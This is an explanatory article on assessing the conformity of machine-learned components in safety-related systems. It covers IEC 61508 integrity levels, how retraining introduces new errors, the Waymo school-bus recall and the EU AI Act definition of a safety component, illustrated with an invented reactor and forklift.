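# Conformity assessment of learned components in safety-related systems

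## Safety functions, learned components and conformity assessment: the basics

Conformity assessment is the demonstration that a product meets specified requirements. For a machine, vehicle or process plant, many of those requirements concern safety, and either the manufacturer or an independent body has to show that the product meets them. A learned component is a part of such a product whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that detects people in camera images. Engineers have decades of experience assessing relays, valves and hand-written software, but their methods suit learned components badly, mostly because nobody can specify the correct output for every input in advance. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), describes a gap between the methods behind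 AI and those that conventional safety standards recommend, and expects "alternative safety arguments" to fill it.

### A reactor and a forklift

Two invented products illustrate the terms. In the first, a chemical plant runs a reaction that gives off heat. A learned controller reads temperatures, pressures and flows, and adjusts the feed and cooling to get as much product as possible. If the cooling falls behind, the reaction heats itself, speeds up and can burst the vessel. An independent temperature trip with no trained components guards against this. It has its own sensor, logic unit and valve, and it shuts off the feed when the temperature passes a fixed limit, whatever the controller is commanding.

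The second product is a driverless forklift in a warehouse where people also walk. A learned planner chooses its route and speed. A laser scanner at the front sweeps a flat beam across the floor, and when any object lies inside a set zone ahead, a safety circuit cuts the drive and applies the brakes. The scanner measures only distance, so a cardboard box stops the forklift just as a foot does. In a variant, the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a camera and a learned person detector, perhaps to avoid stopping for boxes. The forklift then brakes only when the detector identifies something as a person.

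### Hazard, risk and safe state

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI systems, reprints the core definitions. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product still carries some risk. The reactor is a hazard whenever it operates, and the size of the risk depends on how often the reaction runs away and who is nearby.

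A safe state is one in which the undesired event cannot occur, whether the equipment is running or shut down. This definition comes from *Concepts and Requirements*, course notes on Marvin Rausand's textbook *Reliability of Safety-Critical Systems*, which add that the equipment must reach the safe state in time. For the reactor, the safe state is a closed feed valve and a falling temperature. For the forklift, it is standstill, but a truck that brakes hard with a pallet raised may drop the load on somebody.

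The intended function is what the product is for, here making a chemical or moving pallets. A safety function has the purpose of preventing or reducing harm; in IEC 61508 it achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. On this reading the reactor's controller and the forklift's planner serve intended functions, while the trip and the stop are safety functions. The line is not always so clean. IEC (2004), in a basic guide to the standard, points out that an ordinary control system may itself carry out a safety function, and then counts as safety-related. (Laws use a further term, "safety component", and define it in differing ways.)

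Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The guide gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power is functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to an input.

In process plants, engineers call a safety function like the reactor trip a safety-instrumented function. It consists of a sensor, a logic solver that interprets the signal, and a final element, usually a valve, that acts on the process. The forklift's stop function has the same parts, with brakes in place of the valve. IEC 61508 covers all of these parts, including any critical action by a human operator. A person detector, however good, is therefore only one part of a safety function.

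Each safety function needs one requirement for what it does and another for how likely it is to do it when needed. The guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The first requirement is that when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The second requirement is a grade, in this case SIL 2.

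### Two kinds of failure and four grades

Random hardware failures come from the decay of physical parts, such as a relay contact that welds shut or a sensor that drifts. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but records from thousands of relays yield a usable failure rate. A systematic failure has a definite cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation removes it. If a programmer enters the reactor's limit as 810 degrees instead of 180, every trip with that software will fail on every demand, even on new hardware. According to ISO/IEC, functional safety first focused on random failures and shifted towards systematic ones as software took over safety functions.

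IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. Its requirements for systematic failures are qualitative, and assessors examine the design, production and testing in more detail as the safety integrity level rises from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most reliable. The target bands below are those of the 2010 edition, as Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces them. PFDavg is the average probability that the function fails on demand, meaning when it is needed to prevent harm. PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

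| SIL | PFDavg (low demand) | PFH, per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A SIL 2 trip may fail on between one in a thousand and one in a hundred demands. The draft definitions for the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), set the lowest failure targets for a single safety-related system at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, while allowing that simple designs might fail less often.

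A trip is idle most of the time, so a fault can stay hidden until someone tests it. If hidden dangerous faults arise at a rate λ per hour and technicians test the trip every τ hours, a fault has on average been present for half the interval when they find it. This gives PFDavg ≈ λτ/2 for a chain without back-ups. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, use hypothetical but realistic rates of 10⁻⁶ per hour for the sensor, 10⁻⁷ for the logic solver and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the valve, which total 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. With one test a year (8,760 hours), PFDavg is about 0.018, which is in the SIL 1 band. With a test every 2,439 hours, it is 0.005, in the SIL 2 band. The valve accounts for nearly three quarters of either figure. To achieve a given SIL, the trip must also meet the software and systematic requirements for that level.

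### Low demand and high demand

The column of the table that applies depends on how often the safety function has to act. A function in low-demand mode has to act no more than once a year, and one in high-demand mode more often than that. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation, and a dangerous failure leads to the hazardous event almost at once.

The reactor trip is a low-demand function, provided the controller rarely lets the temperature reach the limit. If the temperature reaches it once in ten years, the demand rate is 0.1 a year. The frequency of hazardous events is the demand rate multiplied by PFDavg, so a trip with a PFDavg of 0.005 would allow 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 events a year, or one in 2,000 years. The demand rate depends on the controller, not on the trip.

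People step in front of the forklift many times a day. Testing the stop once or twice a year hardly helps, because someone will probably step in front of the forklift again before the next test, so a failure rate per hour is the more sensible measure. Intertek adds that developers sometimes can't choose the mode themselves, because product standards such as the machinery standard ISO 13849 can prescribe high-demand or continuous mode.

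The once-a-year boundary between low and high demand is a convention, and functions close to it can get odd results. Lundteigen and colleagues study a valve that has to open when the pressure in a flare system gets too high, with a mechanical device as a second defence. At two demands a year, the valve function needs a PFDavg of 0.005, which means SIL 2. At twenty a year, with the same tolerable risk, it needs 0.0005, which means SIL 3. The permitted PFH does not depend on the demand rate. In both cases it is 0.01 failures a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, allows either measure for high-demand functions and gives no guidance on choosing between them. A SIL is therefore hard to interpret without its demand mode and measure.

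### What a learned component is, and what it lacks

To build the forklift's person detector, engineers collect images, mark the people in them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs match the marks well enough. In most products the manufacturer then freezes the parameters, so that the delivered network is the one that went through the tests. ISO/IEC warn that continued learning in service undermines verification, because the behaviour moves away from what people tested. Later updates are still possible, but someone has to make each one deliberately.

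Freezing a trained network stops its behaviour from changing but does not tell engineers what that behaviour is. The reactor trip's complete specification is to close the valve above the limit and otherwise leave it open, so an engineer can check the response to any reading. "Report every person" is a good requirement for the person detector, but it refers to people, while the network's input is a grid of pixel values. Nobody has a rule for which grids contain a person, and if such a rule existed, there would be little need to train a network. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) uses the term "semantic gap" for this lack of a specification that gives a concrete relation between input and output.

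For a learned component, the data takes the place of the specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US research agenda, argues that such a specification will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. For inputs that lie between two training examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the output should lie between the outputs for those examples. Some learning methods make smoothness hard to ensure. A system can also learn the wrong pattern in training, as when one built to tell bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background.

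Conventional software often has a poor specification too, and in 2004 the IEC listed incorrect specifications and omissions among the causes of dangerous failure. But an engineer who finds a gap in that kind of specification can write the missing requirement. For the person detector, the best available repair is more data, which narrows the gap by an amount that is hard to state.

The problem is also worse for some learned components than for others. ISO/IEC observe that where a known scientific relationship links the key quantities, a model can be transparent and sufficiently complete, and it can then be shown to be compatible with safety requirements. The reactor's controller uses a few physical measurements, and chemists understand a good deal about how they are related. It is probably closer to that case than a camera network is, although the National Academies caution that controllers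 from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can behave unstably.

Under IEC 61508, a frozen detector that misses a person has failed systematically. Given the same image and healthy hardware, it will normally miss that person again on every truck in the fleet, and replacing parts will not fix it. The hardware calculation above is not a basis for treating the detector's error rate on test images as a PFH, even though the misses look random in the warehouse because no two images are quite alike.

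Functional safety standards have been slow to cover AI. As late as 2024, ISO/IEC wrote that mature standards did not cover it and that some explicitly forbade it. The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on part 1 of the third edition ended on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) list a clarification on artificial intelligence among the changes. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Under the draft scope on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the new edition applies directly to one class of AI software, and to a second class only with the extra requirements of a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

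### Who assesses, and against what

In a first-party assessment, the manufacturer assesses its own product. In a second-party assessment, the customer does, for example when the warehouse operator sends engineers to audit the forklift maker before signing the order. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is a body with no stake in the product as maker or user. Many IEC 61508 certificates come from third-party certification bodies, since IEC itself does not attest conformity to its standards.

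A notified body is a third party with a legal mandate to assess conformity. Under EU law, a national authority must first assess an organisation and designate it for a particular piece of legislation. The organisation may then carry out the conformity assessments that the legislation reserves for notified bodies. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a notified body to assess some safety components that use machine learning, using one of several procedures known as modules. Locherer and colleagues repeat a concern from earlier work that there may not be enough notified bodies to assess AI-based safety systems.

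European product laws state their safety requirements broadly and leave the engineering detail to standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard, written at the European Commission's request, whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Publication gives the standard legal effect. Without it, even a technically excellent standard is only useful evidence.

That legal effect is the presumption of conformity. If a manufacturer builds the forklift's scanner stop to a harmonised standard, the authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. Manufacturers may ignore the standard and prove conformity in some other way, but then they bear the burden of explanation. The presumption is most useful where a standard describes the technology in detail, as it can for a scanner and a relay.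 A manufacturer has much less to rely on for the camera variant. Locherer and colleagues find that AI still lacks the kind of concrete, systematic assessment methods, accepted by notified bodies, that have long been available for conventional software.

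## Why a change in a learned component can change the whole system

Suppose the camera variant of the forklift has passed its assessment and works in several warehouses. The manufacturer will eventually want to retrain the person detector, perhaps because customers complain that it misses workers in a new style of winter jacket. The National Academies expect such updates to be routine, because any system in an open environment meets things its training data lacked. Its makers therefore need a standing process for collecting the new cases and retraining. How much of the old evidence still applies to the updated forklift depends on how far the effects of retraining spread, inside the detector and beyond it.

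### Training entangles the inputs

Changing one line of conventional code leaves the other lines as they were, but training adjusts all of a network's parameters together to reduce the total error over all the training images. If the manufacturer adds 2,000 pictures of winter jackets, training on them adjusts the same parameters that the network uses for summer clothes and empty aisles.

Drawing on Google's experience with live systems, Sculley, Holt and colleagues used the name CACE, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", for the way a change in one part of a machine learning system can affect the rest (*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, 2015). If the distribution of one input's values changes, retraining may change the weight of every other input. Adding or removing an input can do the same. The principle also applies to changes in the learning settings, the selection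 of data and the rule for when to stop training.

Suppose part of the reactor's learned controller estimates the temperature from two equally noisy thermometers, A and B. The best estimate is their average, so training gives each a weight close to 0.5. The plant then replaces A with a cheaper thermometer that has twice the noise. The best weights are inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so after retraining A has a weight of 0.2 and B has 0.8. B has not changed, but a fault that makes it read 10 degrees low now lowers the estimate by 8 degrees instead of 5.

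An engineer can see what an update does to a model with two weights, but nobody can read its effect from the roughly 12 million parameters of ResNet-18, a small image network by current standards. A retrained network usually gives the same answer as before on most images, but before testing, the engineer has no good reason to believe that any particular answer has stayed the same.

### Better on average, newly wrong in places

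Several research groups have measured how often a new model fails on inputs that the old model handled correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of image classifiers on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It measured the share of test images that were "negative flips", meaning that the old model classified them correctly and the new one did not. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) measured the same share on the original categories after a classifier had to learn additional ones.

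| Change | Error before | Error after | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design and data, trained again (Yan and colleagues) | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Larger network, same data (Yan and colleagues) | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Twice as many training images per category (Yan and colleagues) | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| Additional categories (Ricci and colleagues) | 25.55% | 28.40% | 9.15% |

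The larger network is a typical upgrade. Its error rate is 4.39 percentage points lower because, out of every 10,000 images, it corrects 928 of the old network's errors and makes 489 new ones. In the first row, the developers changed only the randomness of the training run. The error rate barely moved, but out of every 10,000 images, the retrained network got 644 wrong that the original had got right.

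Ricci and colleagues attribute their high figure to smaller margins. A classifier gives each category a score, and the margin is the gap between the score of the correct category and the highest score among the others. New categories fall between the old ones and shrink the margins, so a slight shift in the scores is enough to change an answer. In a second comparison, the error on the original categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images went from being classified correctly to incorrectly.

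Yan and colleagues still found negative flips when they started training from the old network's parameters instead of from scratch. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate of negative flips for another common method, in which developers train a general pretrained model on the old and new data together. An updated model can also label an image correctly but be less robust, so that a small disturbance to the image now changes the answer. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this kind of regression, which *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats separately from negative flips.

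Developers can reduce the number of negative flips, but none of the methods described here eliminated them. Yan and colleagues add a training penalty when the new model's outputs move away from the old model's, and make it heavier for images the old model got right. For the network trained twice, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of images. For the larger network, it cut them from 4.89% to 2.90%, but overall error rose from 25.85% to 26.32%, so the manufacturer gives up some of the improvement. Averaging sixteen networks reduced the rate to 1.70% in the first case, but required running about sixteen times as many parameters. Ricci and colleagues reduced the rate from 9.15% to 6.02% with a method that protects the old margins.

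Developers also cannot easily predict which images a classifier will newly get wrong after a change. Yan and colleagues estimated the classifier's uncertainty about each image. The newly misclassified images tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many others.

### The crouching workers

These figures come from benchmark photographs and from classifiers that are wrong a fifth to a third of the time. A forklift's person detector would be much more accurate, and if an updated detector misses 1.5% of people, it cannot newly miss more than that. An invented example with more realistic numbers shows what a negative flip could mean in a warehouse.

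The manufacturer has 10,000 test images with people in them. The old detector misses people in 200 of them and the retrained one in 150. The retrained detector finds people in 110 of the images where the old one missed them, but misses them in 60 where the old one found them. The results are quite different for the 500 images that show crouching workers.

| Test images | Old misses | Fixed | Newly missed | New misses |
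|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching workers (500) | 10 (2%) | 5 | 45 | 50 (10%) |
| Everyone else (9,500) | 190 (2%) | 105 | 15 | 100 (1.05%) |
| All (10,000) | 200 (2%) | 110 | 60 | 150 (1.5%) |

A release note could truthfully list a quarter fewer misses, even though the detector is now five times as likely to miss a worker who crouches to pick something off a low shelf. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because the detector's results changed on 50 of the crouching images and got worse on 45 of them.

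According to the National Academies, training tends to produce such trade-offs because learning methods lower the overall error by accepting worse performance on rare cases in return for better performance on common ones. Here the new detector misses 40 crouching workers that the old one detected, but detects 90 other people that the old one missed, which is an improvement if every image counts the same. The National Academies propose dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and setting an error target for each, with stricter targets where the harm would be worse. This would reveal the problem with crouching workers, but only if somebody had thought to treat posture as a scenario and labelled the images for it. Otherwise, the manufacturer sees only the overall result in the last row of the table.

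The 60 new misses in the example are a plausible number. Yan and colleagues compare the actual number of negative flips with the number expected if the two models made their mistakes independently. For the detectors, the expected number is 147, which is the 9,800 images the old detector got right times the new detector's miss rate of 1.5%. The 60 new misses are 41% of that. In the experiments, the share was 27% for the larger network in the first table, 30% for the network trained twice, and 43% for the classifier with additional categories. The example also assumes that the new misses are concentrated among crouching workers, which those experiments do not test.

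### Equal scores, different detectors

An update can change a detector's behaviour even if the manufacturer accepts it only when the new detector scores at least as well as the old one in every tested scenario. Yan and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, ResNet-152, which differed only in the random values at the start of training. Both reached an accuracy of 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each network was right on half of those images, switching from one to the other would introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the test images without changing the score.

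Many different models can fit the same training data and reach the same test score, and random details of the training run decide which one the manufacturer gets. This is usually called underspecification, a term that Alexander D'Amour and colleagues brought into wide use in machine learning in 2020.

For safety, it matters how often each mistake comes up in use. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability of a frozen model *f* as

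P(failure) = Σₓ Pr(x) · 1[f(x) is wrong].

The sum runs over all possible inputs *x*. Pr(x) is the probability that the input occurs, and the last factor is 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 otherwise. A test score estimates this sum for the mixture of inputs in the test set. Two models with the same score can get different inputs wrong, so their failure probabilities can differ when the mixture changes.

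Suppose one detector has learned to rely on high-visibility vests and another on the outline of the body. If everyone in the test images wears a vest, the two may score the same. If visitors then walk through the warehouse without vests, only the second detector works well. Yan and colleagues' figures show that equal scores are weak evidence of equal behaviour, but they come from a single test set, so a manufacturer cannot use them to estimate how much two detectors would differ in a case like this.

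### Filters and planners tuned to the old errors

Few machines act on a single output of a learned component. Pai works through an aircraft system in which a camera and a network detect no-entry signs at an airport. The crew gets a warning only if the network has reported the sign in a required number of images out of twelve. Pai derives that number, and the share of single images that the network may miss, from a safety target. The assessment allows a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs, which Pai halves because an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight. If the manufacturer installs a network with a different miss rate, somebody has to redo the calculation.

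A similar filter on the forklift shows how strongly the result can depend on the network. Suppose the truck brakes once the detector has reported a person in at least three of the last five images, so that a single false report does not stop it. The filter fails on a run of five images if the detector misses the person in three or more. With a miss probability *p* for each image, and misses that are independent of each other, the probability of that is

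10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

For crouching workers, *p* is 0.02 with the old detector, and the filter fails about once in 13,000 runs. With the new detector, *p* is 0.10, and the filter fails about once in 117 runs. The fivefold increase in *p* makes the filter fail about 110 times as often, although the filter itself has not changed.

Assuming that misses are independent is also optimistic. Five successive images of the same crouching worker look almost alike, so a detector that misses the worker in the first will often miss them in the rest. In the extreme case, where it misses the worker in either all five or none, the filter does not help, and a miss rate of 2% per image means failure in 2% of runs. An update could therefore make the filter ineffective without changing the miss rate, by making misses cluster.

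Sculley and colleagues describe several ways in which later parts of a system come to depend on the faults of earlier parts. One is through an input that has always been slightly wrong. If a thermometer on the reactor has read two degrees high for years, the learned controller has probably learned in training to compensate for the error, so recalibrating the thermometer makes the controller's response wrong. Another is the correction cascade. For cold stores, the forklift manufacturer might train a small second model to correct the detector's output for people in thick clothing. An improved detector makes different mistakes, which the old corrections no longer fit, so the combination may do worse than before. Engineers may then be unable to improve either model alone without making the whole system worse.

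The same can happen with two detectors that back each other up. If each independently misses 2% of people, both miss the same person in 0.04% of cases. Suppose an update halves one detector's miss rate to 1%, but the other detector misses all the people that the updated one still misses. Both then miss the same person in 1% of cases, 25 times as often as before. This is the worst case, but Sculley and colleagues warn of this effect in systems that combine several models.

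Problems can also arise while old and new versions are in use side by side. An image search system stores a numerical code for every picture and compares it with the code of the query. *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Alleviating Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (2022) reports that accuracy can be lower after a new model has recoded a fifth of the stored pictures than when all the stored codes were old. Similarly, a forklift that finds its position by comparing camera images with stored codes of landmarks could lose track of where it is during an upgrade.

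The engineers who update a learned component may not know all the parts that depend on it. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that read a model's output without its owners' knowledge. For example, a warehouse operator might use the detector's logs to count people in each aisle and plan deliveries around them. Companies seldom update deployed classifiers, even though researchers steadily improve them. Yan and colleagues think this is because an update could break the surrounding system.

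### People and surroundings adapt too

Workers who walk past a forklift every day learn how it behaves. If the old planner slowed the truck whenever somebody stood at the end of an aisle, they will have learned that they can step out. A new planner that slows down later may keep to every specified distance and still surprise them. At the reactor, operators who are used to how the old controller behaves may intervene too early or too late with a new one. A controller that runs closer to the temperature limit also changes how often the trip has to act.

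In Pai's formula, the update to the planner changes Pr(x), the mixture of situations, while the detector stays the same. In the example with the crouching workers, this change can determine whether the new detector is better than the old one. The new detector misses 10% of crouching workers and 1.05% of everyone else, while the old one missed 2% of both. The new detector is therefore better overall only if fewer than about 10.6% of the people the trucks encounter are crouching. Crouching workers make up 5% of the people in the test images, but their share could easily exceed 10.6% if a new planner sends the trucks through aisles with low shelves. The new detector would then miss more people than the old one, despite its better result on the test set.

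Sculley and colleagues call it a "hidden feedback loop" when two systems influence each other through the world. In their example, one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews. Improving one changes what visitors click on, which changes the other. A direct loop arises when a model affects its own future training data. For instance, a planner that avoids busy aisles will collect few pictures of people for the next round of training.

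The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for regressions after retraining. Sculley and colleagues argue from experience and examples but give no measured rates, and the forklift cases here are invented. This mechanism is also the hardest to test before release, because the workers have not yet had time to adapt to the new version.

### A software release and stopped school buses

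A change in one part of a system can cause trouble through another. Waymo reported such a case in its driverless taxis to the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, in December 2025 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In many US states, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down, but some then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the bus's stop arm was still out.

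The cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

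Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and, through its own monitoring, found the first known event, which occurred on 22 September. In October its engineers traced the cause while analysing a rise in such events. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to issue a recall. It reported 12 citations and no collisions.

In the filing, Waymo refers to "changes to the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents" but does not state whether a trained model makes the predictions, and it left the form's field for the cause blank. The case is good evidence that an update to one part can turn an old, unchanged feature into a hazard, but not that learned components are worse in this respect than hand-written ones.

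The correction may not have been enough. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy because a majority of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025. The period after the fix is much longer than the period before it, so this majority does not show that incidents became more frequent. The incidents may also have different causes. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, the NTSB, describes one from 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin, Texas, had stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. An assessor judging a change in such a system therefore has to consider the remote assistants as well as the software.

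### What conventional software shares, and what it does not

A sceptical engineer could reply that none of this is peculiar to machine learning. Changes in conventional software also propagate, sometimes disastrously. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code left in place. Programmers also tune filters to the quirks of a sensor driver, and workers get used to how a hand-written planner behaves. Software engineers were testing for regressions long before learned person detectors existed.

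Good design can also limit the effects of a change. In the original forklift, a retrained planner may choose odd routes, but the laser scanner still stops the truck when something is in its zone. At the reactor, the engineers can limit how far and how fast the controller may move the valves, and the trip shuts off the feed at the same temperature as before. Where one model uses another's output, Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old version until somebody has checked the new one. The drawbacks are stale data and several versions to maintain.

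This reply is largely right about planners and controllers, because their dangerous outputs show up in quantities that a simple device can measure, such as distance, speed or temperature. It works much less well for the person detector. A check can reject a late or malformed output, but "nobody there" is a valid output, and only another way of detecting people can show that it is false. The hazard in the camera variant is a missed person, and an interface with checked limits does not catch that error.

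Much of the difference between learned and conventional software is one of degree. With both, people adapt to the system and downstream parts depend on errors in the old version, though hidden dependence is probably more common with learned components. Compilers and similar tools can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but Sculley and colleagues found that tools for tracing dependencies on data were far less common.

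With well-separated conventional code, an engineer can show before running any test that a change to the route display cannot reach the braking routine, and can limit the new tests accordingly. A written specification also states what the changed part should do. Retraining a learned component may change any of its parameters, so the engineer cannot rule out effects elsewhere within the component, and most such components never had a specification of this kind. The assessor therefore has to rely on measured error rates, which apply to only one version of the model and must be measured again for the next. According to Pai, aviation guidance for conventional software deliberately avoids failure probabilities and relies on a rigorous development process, whereas Pai expects regulators to demand numerical targets for learned components.

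Even this difference is smaller for components with few inputs. If the reactor's controller reads six measurements, and engineers divide the range of each into 20 levels, there are 64 million combinations. A computer can run all of them through the old and the new controller and list every point where the commands differ by more than a set amount. The engineers still have to assume that the commands don't change unexpectedly between the points, and the number of combinations grows quickly if the controller also uses past readings. If a component's input is a camera image of a million pixels, they can compare the two versions only on images somebody has collected.

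## Deciding whether the learned component performs a safety function

Retraining can introduce new errors into any learned component, but an assessor needs to worry about them only where somebody could get hurt. A component is relevant to safety if it is there to prevent or reduce harm (the "purpose test") or if its failure could endanger someone (the "failure test"). European law and the technical guidance on functional safety both use some version of these tests, but they sort components differently.

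### The EU definition of a safety component

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "safety component" as a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended this definition in July 2026. It kept both tests but specified that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

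According to Recital 7 in its preamble, the amendment changed the definition because the old one was unclear enough to put more systems in the AI Act's high-risk class than their risks justified. Under the recital, the provider (roughly, the company that puts the AI system on the market) determines the intended purpose. A system has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or the non-safety aspects of quality control. Being inside a regulated product does not by itself give a system a safety function.

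An optimiser can still be a safety component. The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of the same list of functions, but under Article 6(1b), a system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is a safety component "notwithstanding" that exclusion. The reactor's controller is therefore not excluded merely because its purpose is a higher yield.

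A safety component is high-risk only if the product containing it must also undergo third-party conformity assessment under one of the product laws listed in the AI Act. For machinery such as the forklift, the amendment leaves most of the resulting duties to machinery law, but the AI Act's definition still determines whether the component is high-risk.

### Four examples from the Commission

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the two tests to a range of products, four of which show what each test covers.

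| Learned component | Purpose the provider might state | Purpose test | Failure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops or slows a robot when someone is in its cell | Preventing injury | Yes | Yes: the robot could strike a person it missed |
| Door timing and obstacle detection in a lift | Efficient operation | No | Yes: the doors could injure a passenger |
| Lane assistance in a car | A better experience for the driver | No | Yes: the car could steer into a collision |
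| Targeting of chemical spray on farmland | Using chemicals economically | No | Yes: the spray could reach people nearby |

For the robot cell, the Commission relies on the purpose test alone, and requires that the intended purpose be to prevent injury. If the factory used the same camera and network only to count the people working in the cell, they would not perform a safety function. The lift is a less convincing example of a component without a safety purpose, because a door needs obstacle detection largely to avoid closing on people. But describing the component as an efficiency feature does not help the provider, since it still meets the failure test.

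An engineer has to consider each way the component can fail separately, because some failures can be harmless and others serious. If a lane assistance system switches off and tells the driver, an attentive driver is about as safe as in a car without it. The danger in the Commission's example comes from unexpected steering. The draft's list of failures includes false positives and false negatives, loss of function, late outputs, drift, and misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions.

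Nothing in the spraying system needs to be broken for it to harm someone. It may find exactly the patches it was trained to find and spray a farm worker standing among them, because nobody gave it the task of detecting people. The Commission still counts this as failure or malfunctioning. This is a broad reading of "failure", but it is sensible for learned components because their errors are mostly systematic.

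The failure test is also limited to dangers that are more than a theoretical possibility and that exist in the context of the actual product. Financial loss, inconvenience and reputational damage do not count. A music recommender in a toy and a system that forecasts crop yields do not meet the test. For process engineers, the most useful examples concern household gas appliances. An AI system that optimises combustion is meant to improve efficiency, but it is a safety component if the appliance's design allows its failure to lead to carbon monoxide, explosion or fire. A system that only optimises the heating schedule is not a safety component if the worst outcome of its failure is a cold house or a high bill.

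The two tests also need different evidence. For the purpose test, the Commission considers the instructions for use, technical documentation and promotional material, which the provider writes. For the failure test, it considers the system's architecture, its failure modes and their effects. A provider can change the purpose by rewriting the manual, but has to change the design to alter what happens when the component is wrong.

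### The guidelines are still a draft

The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes. The amended definition appeared in the Official Journal the next day. The software vendor Secure Privacy reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. The Commission also said it would consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, before adoption. Its news item on the Board's November meeting, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), does not mention the guidelines.

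The draft therefore quotes the old definition. This hardly matters for the purpose test, because the draft already tied a safety function to the provider's intended purpose, in nearly the same words that the legislators later enacted. The failure test matches less closely, because the draft covers failures that "could" endanger someone, while Article 6(1b) uses "would". This difference matters to a manufacturer with a borderline component.

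The definition also covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose a learned planner serves a warehouse that people never enter, and the worst it can do is knock over the racks. It looks like a safety component under the definition, but Article 6(1a) could exclude it as a system for automation, and Article 6(1b) would not reverse the exclusion. The text equally supports the view that an error which wrecks the racks is not a "non-safety related" aspect of automation, so Article 6(1a) would not exclude the planner.

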